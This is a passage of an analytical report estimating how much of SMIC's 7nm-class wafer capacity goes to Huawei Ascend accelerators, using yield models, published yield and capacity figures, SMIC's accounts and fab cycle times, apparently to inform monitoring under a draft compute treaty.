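If the 950 used four 200 mm² dies instead of two larger ones, the same formulas would give about 205 good dies per wafer, enough for 51 packages. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) uses this reasoning to argue that smaller dies and advanced packaging could give Chinese designers reasonable yields and large volumes.

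### When defects cluster

Real defects tend to cluster, for example where a particle has scratched the wafer or a machine has processed one area badly. One defect is enough to ruin a die, so when several fall on the same die, more of the other dies work. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* therefore calls the simple Poisson formula badly pessimistic for large chips.

The most common alternative is the negative binomial model, which adds a clustering parameter, α:

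yield = (1 + D × A / α)^(−α)

A low α means that defects cluster strongly. With α = 2 and the same 0.2 defects per cm², the phone die's yield rises only from 81% to 82%. Yield rises from 45% to 51% for the Ascend 950's compute die and from 26% to 36% for the 910C's, so the wafer would make 36 Ascend 950s or 14 Ascend 910Cs.

The value of α for SMIC isn't public. According to *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture*, the effect of clustering practically disappears once α exceeds 4 or 5. *Simultaneous Multi-die Floorplanning and Technology Assignment* (2025) uses α = 10 for 7nm technology in its cost model for dividing a design among several dies. At that value the 910C die would yield 29%, close to the Poisson figure. For these chips, the choice of yield model matters less than the choice of defect density.

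### The yields reported for SMIC

The published Ascend yields come from news reports and one bank analyst. The table converts each yield into a defect density with the Poisson formula (D = −ln(yield) / A), taking A as 665 mm² for the die in both the 910B and the 910C.

| Chip | Reported yield | Origin and date | What counted as good | Implied defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 20% | Chosun Biz, before the 910C's design was final | Unclear: either usable or flawless | 0.24 |
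| Ascend 910B | about 50% | Reuters' sources, November 2024 | Not stated | 0.10 |
| Ascend 910C | about 20% | One Reuters source, November 2024 | Not stated | 0.24 |
| Ascend 910C | nearly 40% | Financial Times, February 2025 | Functional chips | 0.14 |
| Ascend 910C | about 30% | Mizuho Securities, May 2025 | Not stated | 0.18 |

The Chosun Biz figure reached English readers through Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields*, which found that automatic translators gave different versions of the Korean. In some, four out of five processors were unusable. In others, four out of five contained defects, which is a much milder claim. Tom's Hardware preferred the milder version because a true yield of 20% would make little financial sense. It also guessed that the main die was slightly larger than its predecessor, which measured 456 mm². At 456 mm², a 20% yield would imply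 0.35 defects per cm² instead of 0.24, so an analyst needs the right die size to make use of a yield figure.

Reuters reported yields of 50% for the 910B and 20% for the 910C in an article carried by the Taipei Times (2024). Huawei and SMIC did not respond to its requests for comment. The 910C combines two dies of the 910B's design, so the lower yield needs explaining. The 20% may refer to finished packages. If half the dies work and a packager pairs them without testing, both dies will work in a quarter of the packages, and some assembly losses would bring that down to 20%. Or the 910C may have had early problems as a new product. Reuters blamed SMIC's lack of advanced lithography equipment, but that would affect both chips.

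The Financial Times reported three months later that the 910C's yield had doubled in a year. In *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, Tsai and Li repeat the newspaper's claim that the Ascend line was making money for the first time, and TrendForce adds that Huawei was aiming for 60%, the industry standard for similar chips. In *Huawei Ascend 910C chip reportedly achieves yield rates equal to NVIDIA H100*, Zuhair quotes the newspaper's definition of yield as the percentage of functional chips made on the line. This is the clearest definition in these reports, but it doesn't specify whether a chip with some parts switched off counts as functional.

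The 30% estimate is from Vijay Rakesh, an analyst at Mizuho. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) took it from another website. It is the most recent of the five but lower than the Financial Times figure. This does not establish a decline, since the two may have counted different things and Mizuho may have relied on older information.

Reuters also stated that advanced chips need yields above 70% to be commercially viable, which is hard to reconcile with a line that turned a profit at 40%. Such a threshold means little without a die size. A 70% yield allows 0.33 defects per cm² on a 107 mm² phone die, but only 0.05 on the 910C's die. *Simultaneous Multi-die Floorplanning and Technology Assignment* uses 0.09 defects per cm² for 7nm generally, which would give the 910C's die a yield of about 55%, close to Huawei's 60% target. The defect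 densities implied for SMIC are mostly about twice as high as the paper's figure.

Yield figures for other products are harder to use. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg figure of 20% for Cambricon's largest dies on N+2, but converting that to a defect density requires a measurement of the dies. A Korean press report reposted on the forum SemiWiki predicted a yield of around 30% for a coming "5nm" process at SMIC. That figure also needs a die size, because a 30% yield would be poor for an accelerator but much worse for a phone chip, which is smaller.

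All five Ascend figures are for chips made on N+2, and the latest dates from May 2025. The Ascend 950 uses N+3, a newer process that may well have more defects. Many 910Cs contained dies from TSMC, so even a correct figure for finished 910Cs may not describe SMIC's output.

A monitor therefore has to work with a range. Du and colleagues do this in their model by drawing the defect density and the clustering parameter at random, many times over, and reporting the whole spread of outcomes. Even without the simulation, a range of 0.14 to 0.24 defects per cm² gives these results:

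| Chip | Finished chips per wafer at 0.24 defects per cm² | At 0.14 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9000s | 461 | 513 |
| Ascend 950 | 27 | 41 |
| Ascend 910C | 8 | 16 |

The phone count changes by only about a tenth, but the 910C count doubles. An analyst who estimates wafer use from sales can therefore be fairly confident about the figure for phones but much less so about the figure for accelerators. Making 100,000 Ascend 950s would take about 3,700 wafers at the higher defect density and 2,400 at the lower.

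The conversion can also be used to check other people's estimates quickly. SemiAnalysis writes that at most 20,000 SMIC wafers a month would produce millions of Ascend dies a month. Even without defects, that many wafers have room for only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, so the claim makes sense only over a longer period. SemiAnalysis also expects a single-digit percentage of SMIC's advanced capacity to be enough for more than a million dies. This is plausible over a year, because at 21 good dies per wafer, a million dies need about 4,000 wafers a month, or 9% of the 45,000 in SemiAnalysis's capacity forecast. If the yield rose to 40%, 2,600 wafers a month would be enough. By raising yield, SMIC can thus make many more accelerators from the same number of wafers, and a monitor who tracks only wafer starts would miss the increase.

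### Selling dies that partly work

Manufacturers can still sell some accelerator dies that have defects. An accelerator contains many copies of the same core, so the manufacturer can switch off a faulty one and sell the chip as a slightly slower model. Tom's Hardware notes that nearly all large processors have some defects and that their designers plan for this. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) calls the resulting yield the effective yield under redundancy and estimates it by simulating defects on a die with spare cores.

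A simpler calculation shows how much selling partly defective dies can raise yield. Suppose that cores cover 80% of an accelerator die, that one defect disables one core, and that Huawei will sell a die with one core switched off. At 0.2 defects per cm², 26% of the 910C's dies have no defect and 35% have exactly one. Four fifths of those single defects fall on a core, which makes another 28% of the dies usable. The effective yield is about 55%, twice the original figure, and the wafer yields roughly 22 Ascend 910Cs instead of 10. The yield of the Ascend 950's compute die rises from 45% to 74%. Phone dies gain less because most have no defects.

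This could explain why the two reports on the 910B differ so much. If 20% of its dies are flawless, 46% are usable under the same assumptions, close to the 50% that Reuters reported. The wafers may have been similar, with Chosun Biz counting flawless dies and Reuters counting dies that Huawei could sell. The 80% is a guess, though, and the reports were months apart.

The Financial Times figure has the same ambiguity. If its 40% counts only flawless dies, SMIC had about 0.14 defects per cm². If it includes dies with one core switched off, the defect density was about 0.27. Dies can also be rejected for missing speed or voltage targets, which Tom's Hardware includes in its explanation of the Cambricon figure, and some of those dies could also go into lesser products. A monitor who obtains wafer-sort results should therefore ask for the number of dies in each sales grade, because a single pass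 rate doesn't distinguish these cases.

### Shares of wafers, chips and computing power

Suppose a fab starts 10,000 wafers in a month, 8,000 with phone dies and 2,000 with Ascend 950 dies. At the illustrative 0.2 defects per cm², it would produce 3.84 million phone processors and 64,000 accelerators. Accelerators would take up 20% of the wafers but make up only 1.6% of the chips.

The accelerators' share of total computing power depends on whether the phones' NPUs count. If they do, the accelerators would have only 25% of the total, because there are so many phones. This uses the TPP of 400 assumed earlier for a phone NPU and 8,000 for the Ascend. But the NPUs are scattered among millions of owners, and nobody can readily train a large model on them. Under an agreement that counts only accelerators, their share would be 100%.

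The number of accelerators is also a poor measure of their combined computing power. TechNode reports that the 910C performs 800 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which makes it equal to about 0.8 of an H100 by TPP. Huawei's newer chip, the 950, is equal to about 0.5. At equal defect density, however, a wafer of 950s provides about 16 H100-equivalents, twice the roughly 8 from a wafer of 910Cs.

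Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. The 910C makes up 29% of the units in that estimate and, by the TPP figures above, about 39% of the computing power. But SMIC could make no Ascend wafers for the 910C this year, if Huawei builds the remaining 910Cs entirely from stockpiled dies.

A monitor who reports an accelerator share has to say what it is a share of. An inspector in the fab can check the share of wafers most directly. The draft treaty sets its threshold in H100-equivalents, so the inspector's figure has to be converted using the die area, the yield, the number of dies per package and the chip's rated speed.

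### Why machine hours barely differ

A monitor can learn little about the mix of products from how busy the lithography machines are, because accelerator wafers take about as long to print as other wafers. Printing time rises with the number of exposure fields on a wafer, and that number is similar across products because chip designers try to fill the field whatever the size of their dies.

| Chip | Dies per field | Field area used | Fields needed to cover a wafer |
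|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9000s | 6 | 642 mm² | about 110 |
| Ascend 950 | 2 | 800 mm² | about 88 |
| Ascend 910C | 1 | 665 mm² | about 106 |

These counts are the wafer's area divided by the field's area, and they assume die shapes that fit well. The real numbers are somewhat higher because some fields overlap the wafer's edge. The phone chip and the 910C need almost the same number of exposures. The 950 needs about a fifth fewer than the phone chip, but each of its fields is larger and takes longer to scan, so the difference in total time is proportionally smaller.

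A die's shape can affect the number of exposures more than its area does. Two dies of 16 by 25 mm fit into a field of 26 by 33 mm, but two dies of 20 by 20 mm don't, although their area is the same. With only one square die per field, the machine would need about 177 exposures for each layer of a wafer, twice as many as with two dies per field. Graening and colleagues include this penalty in their cost model as extra exposures and scanner time. The penalty would be visible in a fab's throughput, but Huawei has a strong reason to avoid it, and a server processor with a badly shaped die would reduce throughput in the same way.

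Most of the other machines, including those that deposit films, etch, clean or polish, treat the whole wafer at once, so they take as long over 596 small dies as over 80 large ones. Extra wiring layers add steps, but the number of layers also varies among phone processors. A monitor who meters machine hours, electricity or chemicals can estimate how many wafers a line processes, but the readings for a month of phone wafers would be nearly the same as for a month of accelerator wafers.

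## Estimating the accelerator share without access to the fab

To estimate SMIC's accelerator share, an outside analyst needs to know how many 7nm-class wafers the company processes in a month and how many of them carry accelerator dies. SMIC publishes neither number. The analyst can estimate the second by working back from the accelerators that reach the market, or by estimating the wafers used for all other products and subtracting them from the total.

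### How many 7nm-class wafers there are

Published figures for the total differ by a factor of three. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called the estimate conservative. The Center for Strategic and International Studies has reported a target of 50,000. In February 2026, Nikkei's sources gave a far lower figure, which Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* reports as fewer than 20,000 wafer starts a month for the whole country, with a goal of roughly 100,000 within one to two years. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) repeats the numbers but describes them as output.

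| Origin | Wafers a month | Fabs | Processes | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 45,000 by end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 | SMIC | 7nm and below | Forecast capacity |
| CSIS | 50,000 | SMIC | 7nm class | Target |
| Nikkei | Fewer than 20,000 in early 2026 | All of China | 7nm and 5nm class | Current output |
| Nikkei | About 100,000 in one to two years | All of China | 7nm and 5nm class | Target |

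The target is the weakest evidence, because it is only what somebody hoped to build. One of the other two figures measures capacity, which is what a line could process if it ran full, and the other measures output, which is what it does process. Growth can't explain the difference between them, because they are only a few months apart. Geographic coverage can't explain it either, since a national figure should be at least as large as SMIC's own.

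Unfinished production lines could explain part of it. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, told analysts that the company had bought some key machines early and might not get the supporting equipment in time to form production lines this year. An estimate based on equipment purchases would count those machines too soon. N+3 also needs more patterning steps than N+2, so the same machines process fewer wafers.

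Tom's Hardware argues that the true figure is low, citing a third estimate, from the bank UBS. It takes UBS to mean that China's total capacity at 22/28nm and below is 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, which would leave SMIC's 7nm lines with considerably less. But the UBS sentence it quotes refers to "combined capacity expansion", which could mean the capacity added in a year. If so, the total would be larger and the argument would fail.

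A Wall Street Journal report of November 2025, summarised by TrendForce, provides better support for a low figure. According to the report, a shortage of domestic AI chips had led the Chinese authorities to ration SMIC's output and direct its limited capacity to Huawei. SemiAnalysis had expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck for Ascend chips by about that time. The rationing suggests that SMIC was still the bottleneck, although officials may also ration in anticipation of a shortage.

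Other fabs add little to the total so far, because only SMIC mass-produces 7nm logic in China. SemiAnalysis cited reports that the fabs it believes Huawei owns and operates could together outproduce SMIC by 2026, but they had not done so by August.

### Counting up from the accelerators

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026: 750,000 of the 950PR, 320,000 of the 950DT and 430,000 of the older 910C. Each 950 uses two compute dies, so the 950s need 2.14 million good dies. At the illustrative 0.2 defects per cm², a wafer yields 64 good 950 dies, so Huawei needs about 33,400 wafers for the 950s. The 910Cs need 860,000 dies, and a wafer yields 21, so they take about 41,000 wafers.

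The total is roughly 74,000 wafers a year, or 6,200 a month. This is 31% of Nikkei's monthly figure of 20,000 and 10% of SemiAnalysis's 60,000. Nikkei's figure is a ceiling, so the share would be higher if the real figure were lower.

More than half of these wafers are for the 910C, although it makes up only 29% of the chips. Its dies are also the least certain to come from SMIC, because Huawei stockpiled dies made by TSMC. SemiAnalysis estimates that stockpile at more than 2.9 million dies. It also estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one die each, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs with two. Those chips contain about 2 million dies in total. If Huawei had taken them all from the TSMC stockpile, about 900,000 would have remained, enough for all of this year's 910Cs.

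That is an extreme case, because Huawei also used SMIC dies in those years and some packages fail. If 80% of packages work, as Epoch AI assumes, the same calculation leaves enough TSMC dies for only about 180,000 910Cs in 2026. SMIC could therefore contribute anywhere from zero to the full 41,000 wafers to the 910C this year.

The uncertain yield (0.14 to 0.24 defects per cm²) widens the range further.

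| Source of the 910C dies | Defects per cm² | Ascend wafers a month | Share of 20,000 | Share of 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC | 0.24 | 7,800 | 39% | 13% |
| SMIC | 0.20 | 6,200 | 31% | 10% |
| SMIC | 0.14 | 4,400 | 22% | 7% |
| Stockpile | 0.20 | 2,800 | 14% | 5% |
| Stockpile | 0.14 | 2,200 | 11% | 4% |

The highest share in the table is about ten times the lowest, even though every row assumes the same 1.5 million Ascends. That total is also uncertain. It is based partly on Huawei's reported plan to ship 750,000 950PRs. Some of the other chips depend on smuggled memory, and Epoch AI calls its estimate of that memory highly speculative. The Wall Street Journal reported the same total, but as the number Huawei expects to ship rather than a count of chips shipped.

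The table assumes no packaging losses, which would raise the wafer count. If a fifth of the 950's packages failed, Huawei would need a quarter more dies to make the same number of 950s. Selling dies with a faulty core switched off lowers the count, by about 40% for the 950 under the earlier assumptions about partly working dies.

A chip is also not always finished in the year its wafer was started. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the accelerator that uses it, and a logic wafer probably takes a similar time. Many Ascends finished in 2026 would then come from wafers that SMIC started in 2025, when the line was smaller. Dividing those wafers by late-2026 capacity makes the accelerator share look too low.

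These figures cover only Huawei. Cambricon reportedly aims to make 500,000 AI chips this year. If each chip used a single die as large as the 910C's, and 20% of those dies worked, Cambricon would need about 2,600 wafers a month. The die size is a guess. Other designers using N+2 would add to the wafer total.

### Why estimates for 2025 differ fourfold

The upward method is only as accurate as the accelerator count it starts from, and published counts for 2025 differ widely. In June of that year, Jeffrey Kessler, the US Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei's capacity to produce Ascends in 2025 would be at or below 200,000. Three months later, SemiAnalysis called a reported figure of 200,000 "significantly off the mark" and gave its own figure of 805,000. Epoch AI estimates 800,000, and TechNode reported a forecast of 700,000.

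Yield is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the official number, although a very low yield could in principle produce it. For SMIC to get only a quarter as many dies from the same wafers, the yield of the 910C's die would have to fall from 26% to less than 7%. That implies about 0.41 defects per cm², far above the 0.10 to 0.24 in published reports for the 910B and 910C.

The two estimates more likely differ because of where the dies came from. SemiAnalysis states that its figure of 805,000 includes chips with dies from both TSMC and SMIC. If Kessler meant the chips Huawei could produce with Chinese-made dies, the estimates are compatible, since SMIC would have supplied enough dies for 200,000 chips and the TSMC stock would have supplied the rest. They contradict each other if he meant every Ascend that Huawei could finish. His statement to Congress didn't include a calculation that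 would show which he meant.

The higher estimates for finished chips are better supported, because they start from the foreign dies and memory that Huawei acquired, and a teardown found such parts in the 910C. The near-perfect agreement between SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI adds less support than it seems to, because Epoch AI's stockpile calculation starts from 13 million stacks of HBM, the same total that SemiAnalysis had published. An error in that total would affect both estimates.

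SemiAnalysis also expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million dies in 2025, enough for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs, and thought many of them would go unused for lack of memory. Elsewhere in the same article, it says that Huawei could have finished 1.175 million Ascends if memory had been no constraint, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.5 million chips those dies would allow. The possibility of unused dies still matters for attribution, because dies in a die bank have already used up wafers but don't yet appear in any count of finished chips.

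The choice between these figures has a large effect on the accelerator share:

| Estimate for 2025 | Dies needed from SMIC | Wafers a month | Share of 45,000 | Share of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler's 200,000, all as 910Cs | 0.4 million | 1,600 | 4% | 8% |
| SemiAnalysis's 805,000, if SMIC made every die | 1.46 million | 5,800 | 13% | 29% |
| SemiAnalysis's forecast of SMIC's die output | 2.5 million | 9,900 | 22% | 50% |

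Each row uses 21 good dies per wafer. The middle row overstates SMIC's part because some of the dies came from TSMC. Still, an analyst who estimated the accelerator share from finished chips in 2025 could have gotten less than half the true value if SMIC was filling a die bank, or several times the true value if Huawei was drawing one down.

### Subtracting phones and everything else

The second method starts with the non-accelerator products. Phone processors are by far the largest group. Epoch AI says only that Huawei's phones ship in the tens of millions. Suppose 40 million phones a year use a 7nm-class Kirin. If the dies are the size of the Kirin 9000s, SMIC would get about 480 good dies per wafer and need roughly 7,000 wafers a month.

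Later Kirins are larger, though. Epoch AI gives the Kirin 9020 an area of 137 mm². A wafer has room for about 459 dies of that size, and 349 of them work at the illustrative defect density. The same 40 million phones would need 9,600 wafers a month, or about 10,400 at the 70% yield Epoch AI assumes in an example.

The 2026 Kirin stacks two layers of logic, so an analyst can no longer assume that each phone uses one die. If 10 million of the 40 million phones had this chip, each with two full dies of 137 mm², demand would rise to 11,900 wafers a month before any losses in joining the layers. This estimate is probably too high, since Huawei folds only the most critical parts of the chip and the second layer may be smaller.

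Shipment figures also include phones without a 7nm-class Kirin, since cheaper models may use an older processor or one bought from another supplier. The analyst therefore has to know which chip each model uses and how many of each model were sold. Teardowns can identify the chip, but sales by model are harder to get.

Wafer use for servers and network equipment is harder still to estimate. SemiAnalysis believes TSMC made Huawei's data-centre processor and the switch chips for its large Ascend systems, on orders from shell companies. If so, these chips use no SMIC wafers. If TSMC has since stopped filling those orders, SMIC may now be making the chips, which have large dies.

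An analyst should leave Cambricon's chips in the remainder when estimating the share for all accelerators, but subtract them when estimating the share for Huawei's Ascends alone.

The following example shows how the errors build up. It uses a range of 14,000 to 20,000 for Nikkei's "fewer than 20,000". The entries for computers, servers and network equipment are assumptions.

| Item | Wafers a month | Uncertainty |
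|---|---|---|
| Total 7nm-class wafers | 17,000 | ± 3,000 |
| Phone processors | − 9,600 | ± 3,900 |
| PCs and tablets | − 1,500 | ± 1,000 |
| Server and network chips | − 1,500 | ± 1,500 |
| **Left for accelerators** | **4,400** | **± 5,200** |

The range for phones runs from roughly 30 million small dies to 50 million large ones at a poor yield. If the errors are independent, their combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 5,200 wafers a month. The remainder is smaller than this uncertainty, so the evidence is consistent with SMIC starting anywhere from zero to almost 10,000 accelerator wafers a month.

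Knowing the exact number of wafers used for phone processors would reduce the uncertainty only from 5,200 to 3,500, which is still most of the remainder.

A larger total makes the result look more precise. With a total of 60,000 ± 10,000 wafers a month, the same subtraction leaves 47,400 ± 10,900. But Huawei's Ascend accelerators use only 2,200 to 7,800 of those wafers. Either SMIC is making many other accelerators, or the total is wrong. SMIC's own accounts help determine which explanation is right.

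### What SMIC's accounts reveal

SMIC reports every quarter how its wafer revenue divides among five applications. The figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from SMIC (2026), and the third-quarter figures come from *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

| Application | Third quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
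| Smartphones | 21.5% | 16.9% | 14.3% |
| Computers and tablets | 15.2% | 15.6% | 18.3% |
| Consumer electronics | 43.4% | 44.2% | 40.6% |
| Connectivity and internet of things | 8.0% | 6.8% | 7.5% |
| Industrial and automotive | 11.9% | 16.5% | 19.3% |

SMIC's results have no category for AI or data centres and don't show where it books Ascend wafers. "Computers and tablets" seems the most natural place. Revenue there grew by about 60% in a year, which would fit rising accelerator production, but ordinary PC chips could also explain the growth.

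The results also do not break revenue down by process. SMIC does report wafer revenue by wafer size, and 300 mm wafers brought in 78.9% of it in the third quarter. That group includes all 7nm-class chips, but also many chips made on much older processes.

The falling smartphone share of SMIC's revenue is poor evidence that SMIC is moving wafers from Kirins to Ascends, because phones also contain many chips made on older processes and demand for phones was weak in general. Nikkei Asia's *China’s SMIC says AI “spillover effects” boosting peripheral chip prices* reports weakness in the smartphone and automotive markets. Smartphone revenue fell by only about 10% over the year, and its share dropped by a third mainly because other revenue grew.

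Revenue from the smartphone category, about $440 million in the third quarter, can still set a rough ceiling on the number of 7nm-class wafers used for phones. Assuming SMIC charged $10,000 per wafer, that revenue would cover at most 14,600 wafers a month. The estimated 9,600 wafers a month for phone processors would account for two thirds of the revenue, leaving the rest for all other phone chips. At $5,000 per wafer, the ceiling would double and be too high to be useful.

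Zhao's comments are more informative than the categories. In The Standard's report, he credited the second quarter's extra shipments mainly to chips other than CPUs and GPUs, which could in theory include Ascends, since Huawei calls them NPUs. That reading is unlikely given his account of the third quarter, when Zhao named specialty memory, controllers and BCD chips, a type common in power management, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). Zhang Xiaorong, director of a technology research institute in Beijing, says in Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026) that such supporting chips mostly use processes of 28nm and above.

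Press reports of these remarks can mislead. Global Times reported that Zhao predicted a 40% increase in demand for "AI chips". The headline of *中芯国际二季度净利润同比增217.5% 人工智能配套芯片收入环比增4成* (2026), from the Chinese business publication Caixin (财新网), instead says that revenue from AI supporting chips alone had already grown 40% over the previous quarter. A reader relying on the Global Times report might add 40% to an estimate of accelerator production, although the figure probably describes power and memory parts.

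SMIC's shipments confirm that Zhao's explanation is at least broadly right. Second-quarter shipments rose by about 160,000 wafers, or 53,000 a month, after converting SMIC's 8-inch equivalents to 300 mm wafers (2.25 to one). That increase is larger than SemiAnalysis's estimate of SMIC's entire advanced capacity at the end of 2025, so most of the added wafers must have come from older processes.

### Checking the total against the accounts

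SMIC's capacity and utilisation figures also provide a check on the estimates of the total. In the third quarter, the company could process 1,116,800 8-inch equivalents a month, or about 496,000 wafers of 300 mm. Nikkei's 20,000 is 4% of that and SemiAnalysis's 60,000 is 12%, so either would fit. But SMIC used 97.3% of its capacity, which The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m* calls near-full. Across the whole company, unused capacity was therefore at most 13,400 wafers a month. If the stated capacity included 60,000 advanced wafers a month, SMIC must have been running at least 46,600 of them.

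It is hard to identify products that would account for all those wafers. Phones, computers, servers and network equipment use 12,600 in the subtraction example. Ascends add 6,200 if SMIC makes all their dies, and Cambricon adds 2,600 under the assumptions above. The total is 21,400, which leaves about 25,000 unexplained. If all of those carried Ascend 950 dies for a die bank, they would yield enough for 800,000 accelerators a month, more than half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in the whole year.

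Revenue supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. At $10,000 each, 60,000 wafers a month would have earned SMIC $1.8 billion in the quarter, about three quarters of its revenue from 300 mm wafers. All its other wafers, including the 8-inch ones, would then have sold for an average of about $480 per 8-inch equivalent, less than half the company-wide average of $1,008. If the 60,000 wafers sold for $5,000 each instead, the others would average about $820, which is much easier to believe. Without a reliable price, the accounts rule out only high volume combined with high prices.

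A total of 45,000 is harder to dismiss. It implies that at least 31,600 wafers were running, which is close to the 28,900 obtained by adding the upper estimates for phones, Ascends and other products. SMIC may also leave new lines out of its stated capacity until customers have approved them, so SemiAnalysis could be right about the machines even if they are not yet producing those wafers. On present evidence, actual output in 2026 is probably closer to 20,000 or 30,000 wafers a month than to 60,000.

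For a total in that range, Huawei's and Cambricon's accelerators would take between a sixth and half of the wafers. The share would be a sixth if yields are good and 910Cs are built from stockpiled dies, and half if yields are poor and there is no stockpile.

An estimate built this way depends on the published number of accelerators, so it can't detect unreported ones. Subtraction could in principle, because unreported accelerators still use wafers. But its error is 5,200 wafers a month, enough to make about 166,000 Ascend 950s, while the draft treaty would supervise a cluster of 32.

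## How fast wafer starts can move between products

Any estimate of the accelerator share describes a particular period, and SMIC can change the mix afterwards. Some of the change is seasonal. Huawei launched its Mate 80 phones in November 2025 and the succeeding Mate 90 series in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design*. Production of processors for an autumn phone has to start in spring or summer, so a monitor who measured the split only in May might find fewer accelerator wafers than in November, even if nobody had changed the plan for the year. Deliberate shifts can be larger and can begin within days.

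### What a fab has to change

If SMIC already makes phone processors and accelerators on the same process, it can shift production toward accelerators by releasing more blank wafers under the accelerator's product code and fewer under the phone processor's. The fab's dispatching software sends the new lots to the same machines. Lots already on the line can't be switched to another product, because their first printed layers fix the layout of the transistors.

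Huawei has a smartphone chip and an AI accelerator on each process: the Kirin 9000s and the Ascend 910B on N+2, and the Kirin 9030 and the Ascend 950 on N+3.

Each of these designs already has a set of masks, and one set can print many wafers. Semiconductor Engineering's 2017 article *Battling Fab Cycle Times* puts the speed of a good lithography machine at 275 wafers an hour. At that rate, one mask could print its layer on 5,000 wafers in about 18 hours. SMIC would still want spare copies, and more if it used a second building. In a survey reported in the same article, mask makers expected a single 10nm or 7nm mask to take about nine and a half days to make. The masks for later layers can arrive weeks after the first wafers start.

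Each die design needs its own probe card, the plate that holds the test needles, for wafer sort. Extra cards and tester time may take weeks to arrange, but accelerator wafers don't reach the testers until months after they enter production.

SMIC is also running almost full, so extra accelerator wafers mostly have to displace other wafers. Wafers spend more of their time in the fab waiting between steps than doing anything else, according to Semiconductor Engineering, and the queues lengthen as the fab fills up. If the accelerator has more wiring layers than the phone chip it replaces, the machines that make those layers could become a new bottleneck.

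Moving a design between N+2 and N+3 is much harder. The standard cells differ in height, so engineers have to redo the layout, order a full mask set and find out why the first wafers yield badly. Bringing up a chip's yield and volume takes around 24 weeks, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association, quoted by EmbeddedRelated, a website for electronics engineers.

| What SMIC needs | Both chips already in production on the process | Design new to the process |
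|---|---|---|
| Qualified design | Already there | Months of redesign, then about 24 weeks to raise yield and volume |
| Masks | Already there; about ten days for a spare | Weeks for a full set |
| Probe cards and test programs | Weeks, while the wafers are in the fab | Probably months, partly while the wafers are in the fab |
| Places in the queue | Days | Days |

SMIC can avoid the redesign by moving machines between processes. It could start fewer Kirin 9020s on N+2 and use the freed machine time for Ascend 950s on N+3, once engineers had qualified those machines for the N+3 recipes. Each N+3 wafer would take more machine time because it needs more mask layers. Semiconductor Engineering expected 80 to 85 mask layers at 7nm and about 100 at 5nm without extreme-ultraviolet machines. If N+2 is close to the 7nm count and N+3 to the 5nm count, giving up 5,000 wafer starts on N+2 makes room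 for only about 4,100 on N+3.

### Five months from blank wafer to accelerator

A wafer's time in the fab is usually estimated by multiplying the number of mask layers by the days each layer takes. Published figures for days per layer vary by more than a factor of two.

| Days per layer | Origin of the rate | 80 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Best fabs, according to Semiconductor Engineering | 64 days | 80 days |
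| 1.0 | Lower end of the average range in both sources | 80 days | 100 days |
| 1.5 | Upper end for Semiconductor Engineering | 120 days | 150 days |
| 2.0 | Upper end for EmbeddedRelated | 160 days | 200 days |

Semiconductor Engineering predicts 80 to 85 days for 7nm, assuming one day per layer. EmbeddedRelated finds that range slightly optimistic and thinks the upper part of one to two days per layer is more likely. SMIC hasn't published its own rate. It also can't save the month or more that a manager at ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, expected extreme-ultraviolet light to save at 7nm.

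The Semiconductor Industry Association gives 14 to 20 weeks in the fab for advanced processes and up to six more for assembly, packaging and test. With the full six weeks, the total is 20 to 26 weeks, or about four and a half to six months. Epoch AI allows five months for memory wafers, which is within this range. If packaging and test take six weeks of that, about 110 days remain for the fab, or 1.3 days per layer for a chip with 83 layers. At the same pace, a chip with 100 layers would take nearly six months in total, so five months may be a little short for an Ascend 950.

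These are averages for ordinary lots. A fab can finish a few urgent lots much sooner by letting them skip the queues, though it can't do this for most of the line at once. Even a few lots can matter under an agreement with a low threshold. At the illustrative yield of 32 Ascend 950s per wafer, one lot of 25 wafers makes 800 accelerators, enough for 25 clusters at the draft treaty's threshold.

### Moving 5,000 wafers a month

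Suppose SMIC moves 5,000 wafer starts a month from phone processors to Ascend 950 dies. At the illustrative defect density, each wafer yields 64 good dies, for a total of 320,000. That is enough for 160,000 packages a month, or about 80,000 H100-equivalents of computing power. Using the range of defect densities reported for earlier Ascends, the total would be between 135,000 and 205,000 packages a month, before any packaging losses.

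| Months since the change | Extra Ascend 950s finished | Extra Ascend 950s still in production |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 160,000 |
| 3 | 0 | 480,000 |
| 5 | 0 | 800,000 |
| 6 | 160,000 | 800,000 |
| 12 | 1,120,000 | 800,000 |

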